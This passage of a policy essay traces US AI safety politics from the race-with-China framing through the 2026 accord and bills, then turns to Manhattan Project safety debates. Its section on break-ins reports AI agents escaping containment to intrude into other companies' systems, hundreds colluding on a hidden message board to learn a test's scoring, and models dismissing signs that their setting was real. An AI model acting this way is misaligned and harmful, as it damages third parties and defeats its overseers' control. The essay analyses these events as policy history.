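Hendrycks and colleagues use the language of security to argue against a bid for AI dominance. They accept that states compete, and recommend AI-enabled weapons and domestic chip factories. But they warn that a country rushing for superiority could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. If it kept control, its rivals would fear for their survival and might sabotage the project before it succeeded, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,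 after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Wang had argued rather differently in January 2025, when he told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

Talking about China gets people a hearing. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Export controls are also binding, whereas American developers can decline most of the safety tests that resulted from the first example.

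The drawback of restating an objection this way depends on which loss in the decision rule the advocate emphasises. An advocate who shows that a careless release could expose the power grid raises A, the loss from an accident, which strengthens the case for any rule that makes one less likely. Saying that the free world will perish unless it beats China raises L, the loss from falling behind, which helps the case for export controls but weakens the case for every rule that might slow an American developer.

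Biden's officials invoked the AI race mainly to justify restricting China, while Trump's officials used it to justify removing rules at home. Safety advocates are only partly to blame, because senators and technology companies had used the race framing for years before Aschenbrenner wrote his essay, and it is difficult to say how much the advocates added. They did make it harder for themselves to object, since someone who has told officials that a lead of months could be decisive will struggle to justify a review that takes months.

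The framing may also make it harder to argue for AI safety in China. At a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant told Sacks and others that the AI Action Plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but it fits the game models, in which each side races because it expects the other to.

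### How the moratorium on state laws failed

Critics can also restate an objection without mentioning a foreign enemy. In the summer of 2025, a coalition concerned mostly with children, states' rights and the power of technology companies blocked a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Congress had nearly passed.

The House had put the moratorium in Trump's budget bill. Under Cruz's Senate version, states that took money from a $500 million broadband programme could not pass AI rules, according to Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*. Sacks and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supported the moratorium. It was also a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Supporters said conflicting state rules would hold back innovation, and many of Trump's advisers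 wanted light regulation to keep the country ahead of China.

The states had a lot to lose from the moratorium because 43 of them had enacted 131 AI regulations since 2016, according to a Stanford count reported in The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025). Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. They argued that the federal government should not stop states from protecting their own residents. This federalism argument suited Republicans because it was already a conservative one.

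Right-wing populists made a different argument. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Steve Bannon's show and told viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). He also said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz. Trump took no specific public position, though Cruz later said the president had privately approved of a compromise.

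Cruz reached that compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican known for her work on children's online safety. They agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and to exempt laws on child safety and on people's images and likenesses (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*). Despite these exemptions, critics said the text would still have blocked state rules that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Cantwell called it "Section 230 on steroids", a new shield for AI companies against lawsuits and state regulation.

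Blackburn withdrew from the deal in less than a day. She said the provision could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her statement in full. On the Senate floor she said that Congress "has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology", while the states had passed laws. She then joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the whole budget bill, cast the only vote against.

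Senators favoured state regulation less strongly than the margin suggests. Andrews counted only four Republicans, including Blackburn, who had vocally opposed the moratorium from the start. Since Republicans held 53 seats, four defectors and a united Democratic party were just enough to remove it. Cruz said his compromise could have passed easily if Blackburn had kept to it. Once she withdrew, the other Republicans had little reason to defend a losing provision, and Cruz urged the Senate to drop it and voted to do so.

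Child protection mattered because it helped persuade a senator whose vote could decide the outcome. She also feared that the moratorium would block Tennessee's Elvis Act, which prohibits using AI to mimic a musician's voice without consent. The law protects the livelihoods of Nashville's musicians, so workers' interests counted too, though they were presented as an artist's right to control the use of their voice. There is less evidence that the wider fear of losing jobs to AI changed any votes, although unions opposed the moratorium and UnHerd had already identified displaced workers as a main concern of the populist right.

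Cruz tried to use the rivalry with China against the moratorium's opponents. He said that China "hated the moratorium", as did Newsom, a teachers' union leader and groups who wanted to "mandate woke AI". PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* notes that he left out the Republican governors and attorneys general who also opposed it. It is hard to accuse 17 governors of his own party of serving a foreign power. Cantwell still used the language of national leadership after her side won, saying the vote would give the Senate time to write a framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership" while protecting consumers.

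The coalition's victory also helped people with quite different worries, because a moratorium could have stopped states from regulating frontier models. By May 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic supported an Illinois bill that would require safety reports from AI developers, similar to laws in California and New York. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called this "reverse federalism" and said similar laws in enough big states would amount to a national standard.

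However, people who worry about catastrophes can't count on the same allies the next time preemption comes up. Cruz had already offered to exempt child safety laws, and the preemption plan in Trump's December 2025 order exempted them too. A senator whose only concern is child safety could accept that exemption and let the laws on frontier models be preempted.

### Objections that restate badly

Concerns about bias are hard to connect to the AI race because the people harmed are Americans and no foreign rival is involved. Kamala Harris tried calling bias and misinformation "existential" threats, which UnHerd found "bewildering". Officials who use that word for extinction or conquest would not apply it to an unfair loan decision. NIST did take up a restated version of the bias concern, but that version protects intelligence analysts, not job applicants. Civil-rights groups did better in the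 moratorium fight because they belonged to a large coalition and did not have to persuade Republicans that discrimination was the main problem.

Loss of control should be easier to present as a security issue, and Hendrycks and colleagues list it beside hostile states and terrorists as a threat to the nation. But until 2026, people who raised it could not name an enemy and could cite few real incidents, so officials who asked for demonstrable risks could say that nobody had demonstrated this one.

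The call to slow down is the hardest objection to restate, because slowing down conflicts with the goal of staying ahead in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that voluntary pauses by industry "cannot change this reality" of states racing for AI. Critics can still argue that haste weakens a country, but officials may accept the warning and respond by building faster and more securely. Even a modest measure can run into this problem. Shortly before signing the June 2026 cyber order, which asked companies to share advanced models voluntarily before release, Trump postponed a similar one. He told reporters he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (*US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted).

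### Safety talks with China

Bessent also restated cooperation with China in a form that suited the administration. In April 2026 he had attacked Sanders for promoting it. Two weeks later, when he announced the safety protocol at the Beijing summit, he said that the two countries could have such talks because "we are in the lead" (CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026)). He doubted that there would be any discussion if China were ahead. He said the United States would put its own "best practices" and "values" into the protocol and then take them to the world.

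In June Bessent presented talks with China as a benefit of winning, telling the Economic Club of New York that the Chinese were willing to talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead". On that reasoning, anything that slows American developers, including a safety rule, also endangers the talks. But someone who accepts that the lead makes China willing to talk could instead conclude that, if the lead is only about eight months, the United States should press for a strong agreement while it still has the advantage.

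In July, former US officials offered another security argument, saying that AI talks with China would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This may persuade hawks, but it is an awkward basis for talks in which each side has to be candid about its accidents.

During the talks in September, Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), he kept chip export controls out of the discussion. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump said he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Both governments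 then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

Xi's appeal fits Bessent's theory, since a country that is behind has an interest in limits on the country ahead. It would also make sense if China's leaders were worried about the technology itself. Only a change in which country is ahead would really test the theory.

By November Bessent was describing plans that safety researchers might have proposed. He said the US and China would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". Trump told NBC that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum,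 according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulations meant to "control and suppress" the technology and would not allow them.

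## How accidents changed what officials would consider in 2026

People who feared losing control of AI had few real incidents to cite until July 2026, when AI agents broke into another company's computers without anyone telling them to. By the end of September, six companies had promised President Trump that they would monitor the alignment of their models. By December, members of Congress were proposing to let the government limit how fast those models improve. The break-ins seem to have achieved what years of argument had not, as the Apollo 1 fire did for spacecraft safety in 1967. But they may not be the only cause, since Trump had signed an order on frontier models before they happened and an election was approaching.

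The warnings were not new. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes exercises the institute ran in April and June 2025, in which an AI system slipped out of control at a leading developer. The exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. In March 2026 a writer in Fortune (2026) pointed out that AI developers, unlike operators of critical infrastructure, had no duty to report rogue agents or let outsiders investigate. The writer also recalled that Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar in 2023 that it could blackmail and hack him, and that few people worried because it could do neither. By 2026 an AI agent could do anything a person could do on a computer. Neither warning led to a federal reporting duty.

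### The June order

A capability, rather than an accident, seems to have prompted Trump's order of 2 June 2026. The month before, Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed members of Congress by how well it found software flaws. Such a model endangers banks and power grids even if it does only what its operators ask.

Trump had postponed a similar order for fear of losing the lead, and he signed Executive Order 14409 in private. Ehsan (2026) wrote in *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order* that it was considerably softer than technology companies and their lobbyists had braced for.

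Trump opened the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* by writing that the United States leads in AI partly "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He then conceded that advanced AI also brings "new national security considerations". He accepted the objection that models can help people attack computer networks, and treated it as a matter of cyber defence and "global AI dominance".

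Most of the order concerns the government's own systems, and it places sensible requirements on agencies. Agencies had 30 days to prioritize defending those systems. The Treasury would set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and coordinate patches. Officials would also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence.

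For frontier models, officials had 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified process for testing how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide when a model was capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework under which developers could:

- ask the government whether a model they were building was covered;
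- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would get early access in order to strengthen their defences.

The 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. It is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the government two days would still be within the framework. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described the 30 days as time to assess models before release, which is true but incomplete.

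The last sentence of the section states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Sam Altman had recommended such a licence to senators in 2023. The sentence restricts only how officials may read the order, so Congress could still create a licence by law.

The new order was a large change from Trump's January 2025 order, which named no safety duties, but it is harder to say whether it was stronger or weaker than Biden's. Biden had required developers to report their test results. Trump's order offered officials access to the model itself, which is better than a report, but only if the developer agreed. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stressed that the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026),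 in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order contained the basic structure of a workable system and regretted that it wasn't mandatory. The White House presented the lack of compulsion as the point of the order, contrasting Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with a president working "hand-in-hand with American industry".

Loss of control does not appear in the order. Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into a computer, including people who use AI agents to do it. He assumed a person would be behind the attack.

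### The break-ins

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that it had found and contained an autonomous AI agent inside its systems. Five days later, according to IST, Hugging Face and OpenAI attributed the intrusion to two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased. In August METR, an independent evaluator, reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Meta also disclosed an incident of its own that month. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and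 they discounted the signs that their surroundings were real.

A sceptic can fairly call these failures of containment. The companies had given the models hacking tasks and left them a way out, which was careless but doesn't prove that AI systems will turn on their makers. The agents did act against their operators' intentions, however, and in the OpenAI case hundreds did so together. The break-in also supported an argument for building AI faster, because Hugging Face had relied substantially on its own AI to detect the intruder.

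Reporters' attitudes changed quickly. AP's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026), published two days after the attribution, described an event "once seen only in science fiction" that some people were calling a warning shot. The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) described its columnist's own change of mind. Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, had once told the columnist he was baffled that so few journalists wrote about the danger. The columnist still didn't write about it, because doing so seemed premature or even "like scaremongering". Soares's argument hadn't changed by the time the column appeared, but the summer's incidents had happened. In Hallin's terms, the column is a rare case of a journalist explaining why they moved a subject from deviance to legitimate controversy.

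### Calls to slow down

Employees of AI companies had asked in July for help in pacing AI development, and Anthropic had backed them. By September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier work, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model over safety concerns, and Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. In October, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Team Human, a new campaign outside the companies, was demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

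A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, so a slowdown probably needs an agreement between companies. But antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. The Associated Press reported that subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, claiming that their leaders' public statements in favour of slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

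The suit matters here because it attached a possible penalty to a safety objection for reasons unrelated to patriotism. The plaintiffs were customers who said they had been harmed. Even if officials in Washington stopped talking about a race with China, companies that wanted to slow down together would still need legal advice.

When the White House replied on 29 September, Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he said would eclipse the Industrial Revolution. Basu summed up his terms to the industry as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The president had heard the objection that AI was moving too fast, with its best-known advocate in the room, but it had not changed his decision.

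### Renaming AI

Trump signed two documents that day. The executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The new term covers whatever the law already defines as AI, and existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. The only consultation the order cites is a poll on Trump's social media account, in which 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

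Trump's stated reason was that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. That has more to do with national pride than with policy, and the order binds nobody outside the government. The order made no concession to safety objections, but it could make one harder to express. Until then, "superintelligence" had meant a system that outthinks the best human minds in nearly every field, and people used the word mainly to express hope or dread about such a system. In official usage, it now also covers ordinary AI, such as a program that sorts mail. Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing that month to ban superintelligence, and to a federal employee who follows the new usage, he would seem to want a ban on all AI.

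There is no evidence that Trump intended this effect. But he did say that people who refused the new term would be "THE ENEMY!", according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). Its author, Jason Blazakis, argued that by choosing this term Trump had entered the dispute over whether AI leads to utopia or disaster. Officials had already accused critics of disloyalty for what they wanted to do about AI, and critics could now face the same charge for the words they used.

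### The White House Accord

The other document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, went much further towards the critics. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It is a page long, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

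1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls are working and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
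4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Amodei had wanted an antitrust waiver for similar discussions, and a voluntary pact can't grant one. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

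The first layer contains the largest concession. In January Hegseth had told the Pentagon to accept "imperfect alignment". In September Trump signed a document in which companies committed to monitor alignment. Its clause about unintended hacking describes the summer's incidents almost exactly, and three of the six signatories had disclosed such incidents. Loss of control had become a legitimate subject in a presidential document, though Trump treated it as a matter of good management rather than a threat to survival.

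The accord has several weaknesses. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The reports go to the company's board, whereas Biden had wanted test results to go to the Commerce Department. The four layers include no instruction to withhold a model that fails.

There were also no deadlines at first. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the president's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October. On 3 December the task force met the companies and set deadlines. Each company must form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. The Chinese financial news item *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (CFi.CN, 2026) adds a year-end deadline for publishing a plan of technical controls in areas such as cyber and biological security, and an end-of-January deadline for minimum internal controls. The board reviews also have a January date, according to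 *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, found no penalty for a company that misses a date. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Whatever its legal status, the companies might reasonably hesitate to break a promise to this president, because Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, is also the director of national intelligence, and they had watched what happened to Anthropic when it refused the Pentagon.

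Amodei signed for Anthropic even though a federal appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude as a supply chain risk four days earlier. He told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, now an adviser to Trump on AI, took the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, defended it by saying that "safety is how trust is earned." This commercial argument is reasonable, since a customer who fears that a model will hack somebody won't buy it, but it doesn't cover harms that customers never notice or that fall on other people.

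### The bills in Congress

Congress had been moving in the same direction, but more slowly. In July, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a House bill based on a draft they had circulated in June. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described the bill that month as potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

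In January Sacks had warned that a "fit of pessimism" could lose the AI race, but by September AI safety had become more urgent, and what one headline called "panic" was bringing the parties together. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected senators from both parties to introduce a safety bill within days. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the 2023 hearing on AI rules, were pressing their leaders for a vote.

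The accidents didn't lead to a floor vote. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch", the third Senate proposal alongside Hawley's and Sanders's ban. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of the three to move. In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

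At the start of December there were three serious proposals for regulating frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compared them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table also includes the draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October.

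| Proposal | Who would test models | Who could stop a release | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary | Keeps stronger ones |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by refusing approval | Keeps stronger ones |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government, but with no binding federal safety standards | Keeps stronger ones |
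| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Overrides those on frontier AI |

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest. Developers could not use a model, even internally, until it met government safety standards. They would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, so a company in OpenAI's position would have to pay for a break-in like the one in July. The regulator could also require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research.

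The call to slow down, which fits badly with the idea of an AI race, had now appeared in a draft law. Celeste Maloy of Utah is the draft's only Republican backer. Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

The MONITOR Act, proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would go back to licensing by requiring approval before any release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues remark in passing that this would formalise "the Trump administration's current approach". If developers already wait for official approval, order 14409 constrains them more in practice than its text requires, and the critics who called the scheme voluntary in name only had a point. Such an informal requirement would be worse than a licence in one respect, because it would have no published standard and no obvious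 way to appeal.

Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act as the political mood changed. The July version would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, but the December version would leave stronger ones in place. This made the bill more acceptable to safety advocates, but Obernolte, its Republican sponsor, is no longer formally a sponsor. Trahan says they are still talking. The revision came when Democrats were about to take control of Congress. None of the three proposals is law.

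### Anthropic's draft

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than even the original FRONTIER Act, although the company might have been expected to make the toughest proposal. Because evaluators would not need a licence, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The same worry applies to the auditors under the White House Accord.

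Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to stop a model, and the judge would give no deference to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of releasing the model. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The burden of proof would therefore fall on whoever thinks a model is dangerous, as it does under the race argument.

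Hashim preferred the draft to FRONTIER on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

Hashim traced the draft to business interests and to Anthropic's treatment by "a capricious executive branch". The second explanation is plausible, because a company that a cabinet secretary has labelled a danger to the nation has good reason to want a judge to check the next secretary's power over it. If that is why Anthropic wrote the draft this way, the Pentagon's retaliation weakened a safety proposal without silencing anyone. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and such a company might dislike strong regulators anyway.

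### Accidents, voters and companies

In June Trump wrote only about people who use AI to attack computers. In September the companies promised him that their models would not attack computers unintentionally, and by December the SAFE AI Act proposed making developers pay for such attacks. The later documents address what happened in the summer's break-ins, so the break-ins probably influenced officials.

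The accidents can't explain everything, because Obernolte and Trahan had already drafted a bipartisan bill in June. Mythos may have been enough to interest them, or they may have found the arguments convincing. Hashim thinks AI safety was "much less politically salient" when they introduced the bill, and that rogue agents and warnings from employees then changed what was possible. On that account, the accidents made existing proposals tougher and more popular.

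The midterm elections are another possible explanation. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the 3 November vote, at a time when polls showed that many Americans were worried about AI. A politician concerned only with the midterms could have dropped the matter afterwards, but the task force set its deadlines in December and the strongest proposals appeared the same week. Both parties, however, were already thinking about 2028. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was urging his party to answer voters' fears with safeguards that still let America move fast. It is also hard to separate the influence of voters from that of the accidents, since the break-ins were among voters' worries.

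The best explanation for why so little of this is compulsory is that the companies wanted it to be voluntary. In 2025 OpenAI asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government, and order 14409 and the accord are both voluntary partnerships. Every measure that would bind developers is still a proposal. But in the spring the companies had no obvious reason to volunteer for outside audits and board committees. By September their models had broken into other people's systems, which gave them a reason.

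The accord's four layers also leave out discrimination and jobs. Biased software has visibly harmed people, so a visible failure is evidently not enough to change what officials will consider. It also helped that the break-ins looked like cyberattacks, which officials already took seriously. An accident in which an AI system quietly denied thousands of people medical care would be a better test of whether harm alone can change officials' minds.

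## Safety objections in the Manhattan Project and the hydrogen bomb debate

When Trump launched the Genesis Mission in 2025, he held up the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the first atomic bombs, as a model of urgency. Its scientists feared for most of the war that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, yet they took some warnings very seriously. Physicists stopped to calculate whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Doctors who warned that the first test could contaminate nearby towns had more trouble getting their warnings taken seriously, and the objections of scientists who questioned dropping the bomb on a city never reached the president.

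### Hazards to the mission

The physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of an atomic explosion might fuse nuclei in the air, releasing more heat and burning the whole atmosphere. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who headed the Manhattan Project's theoretical division. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, as responding that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

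Teller and two other physicists wrote up the answer in August 1946 as Los Alamos report LA-602. They compared the energy that hot air loses as radiation with the energy that fusing nitrogen would add:

safety factor = energy lost / energy gained

A fire can spread only if this factor falls below 1. The physicists deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide, and the factor still stayed above 1. It fell to about 1.6 at temperatures above 100 billion degrees, which no bomb then planned could produce in enough air. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. They wrote the report a year after the first test, so it can't show exactly which calculations the project relied on beforehand.

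Compton's remark contradicts the fifth premise of the race argument, that losing would be worse than an accident, even though the loss he had in mind was a world war. But the calculation was reassuring, so nobody had to delay the work for safety. The physicist Percy Bridgman raised a similar worry about underwater tests in 1946. He thought the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe was "exceedingly weak". His letter reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, with no clear effect.

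Secrecy created another hazard. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman described how the physicist Emilio Segrè visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution. The Army had told them almost nothing about the material. Its officers had considered the danger of an explosion but believed the plant would never hold enough purified uranium for one. They didn't know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective, so a solution needs perhaps a hundredth as much uranium to start a deadly reaction.

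The Army first complained that information from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had upset people. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had Segrè survey the plant while two groups calculated safe quantities. On Oppenheimer's advice, Feynman then told the officers that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff knew how the process worked, and the officers gave way. Feynman told this story for laughs about thirty years later and may have embellished the dialogue, but it is believable that the Army gave way because an accident would have killed workers and deprived the project of its uranium.

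Los Alamos was slower to deal with its own accidents. Its scientists brought pieces of uranium or plutonium together until they were nearly critical, meaning almost able to sustain a chain reaction. Malenfant (1996), in *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents*, counted four accidents between July 1945 and May 1946. Harry Daghlian died after one in August 1945, and in response, managers banned doing hazardous experiments alone.

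On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin offered to demonstrate the procedure to a colleague "in about two minutes". Raemer Schreiber, working in the same room, said he would leave if Slotin did it that fast but would stay if he took half an hour. A week later Schreiber explained that he hadn't meant it seriously, because everyone trusted Slotin's judgement. According to Los Alamos History's *The Slotin Accident*, Slotin's screwdriver slipped and he died nine days later. The laboratory then suspended all assembly by hand until it could do the work by remote control. Malenfant blamed managers for ignoring the lessons of the earlier accidents. Everyone accepted that the hazard was real, but the laboratory adopted the full remedy only after two deaths, and after the war, when delay mattered less.

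### The fallout warning

Los Alamos scientists Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee warned in June 1945 that Trinity, the first test of the bomb, might drop radioactive dust on towns in New Mexico and force people to evacuate. Hirschfelder later recalled that "very few people believed us" (National Security Archive, 2024).

James Nolan, an Army doctor, went to Oak Ridge to give Groves a plan for monitoring and evacuation. By Nolan's account, Groves read it and asked, "What's the matter with you, are you a Hearst propagandist?" William Randolph Hearst owned newspapers known for sensational stories, so Groves was accusing Nolan of scaremongering.

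The story rests on Nolan's memory, as he told it years later to Lansing Lamont, a journalist writing a book about the test. The Nuclear Museum gives a slightly different wording. The National Security Archive dates the meeting to 19 July, three days after the test, which must be a mistake for June. But the meeting did take place, and the remark fits Groves's concerns. He feared that trucks and military police in small towns would attract reporters.

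Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, eventually persuaded Groves to approve the plan. The doctors' warning succeeded partly because Groves wanted to avoid lawsuits, and radiation records would help the government defend itself. On the day of the test, about 140 soldiers stood ready with tents and food for 450 people, and a cover story that an ammunition dump containing gas shells had exploded.

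The standard for acting on the warning had become much looser. Nolan's plan assumed that nobody should receive more than 5 roentgens of radiation in one exposure, which was already fifty times the official daily limit. Six days before the test, Oppenheimer approved evacuation only for a total dose of 60 to 100 roentgens. The doctors could not overrule him because their group had only "an advisory capacity", as Hempelmann put it in *Health and Monitoring Organization and Preparations*.

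Nobody evacuated. Warren told Groves afterwards that the dust had been potentially "a very serious hazard" across a band almost 90 miles long. In a private letter to Nolan, he wrote, "Boy what a narrow escape." He thought a steady wind would have killed many people. The planners had overlooked the Ratliffs, a couple living with their grandson near a canyon where the radiation was high. Louis Hempelmann, the Los Alamos medical director, estimated that they received 47 roentgens in two weeks, against a limit of 1.4. He visited them several times. "So we just assumed we got away with it," he said years later, explaining that neither side could prove any harm. This reasoning put the burden of proof on the family, although apparently nobody had told them of any risk to their health.

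### Who could object to using the bomb

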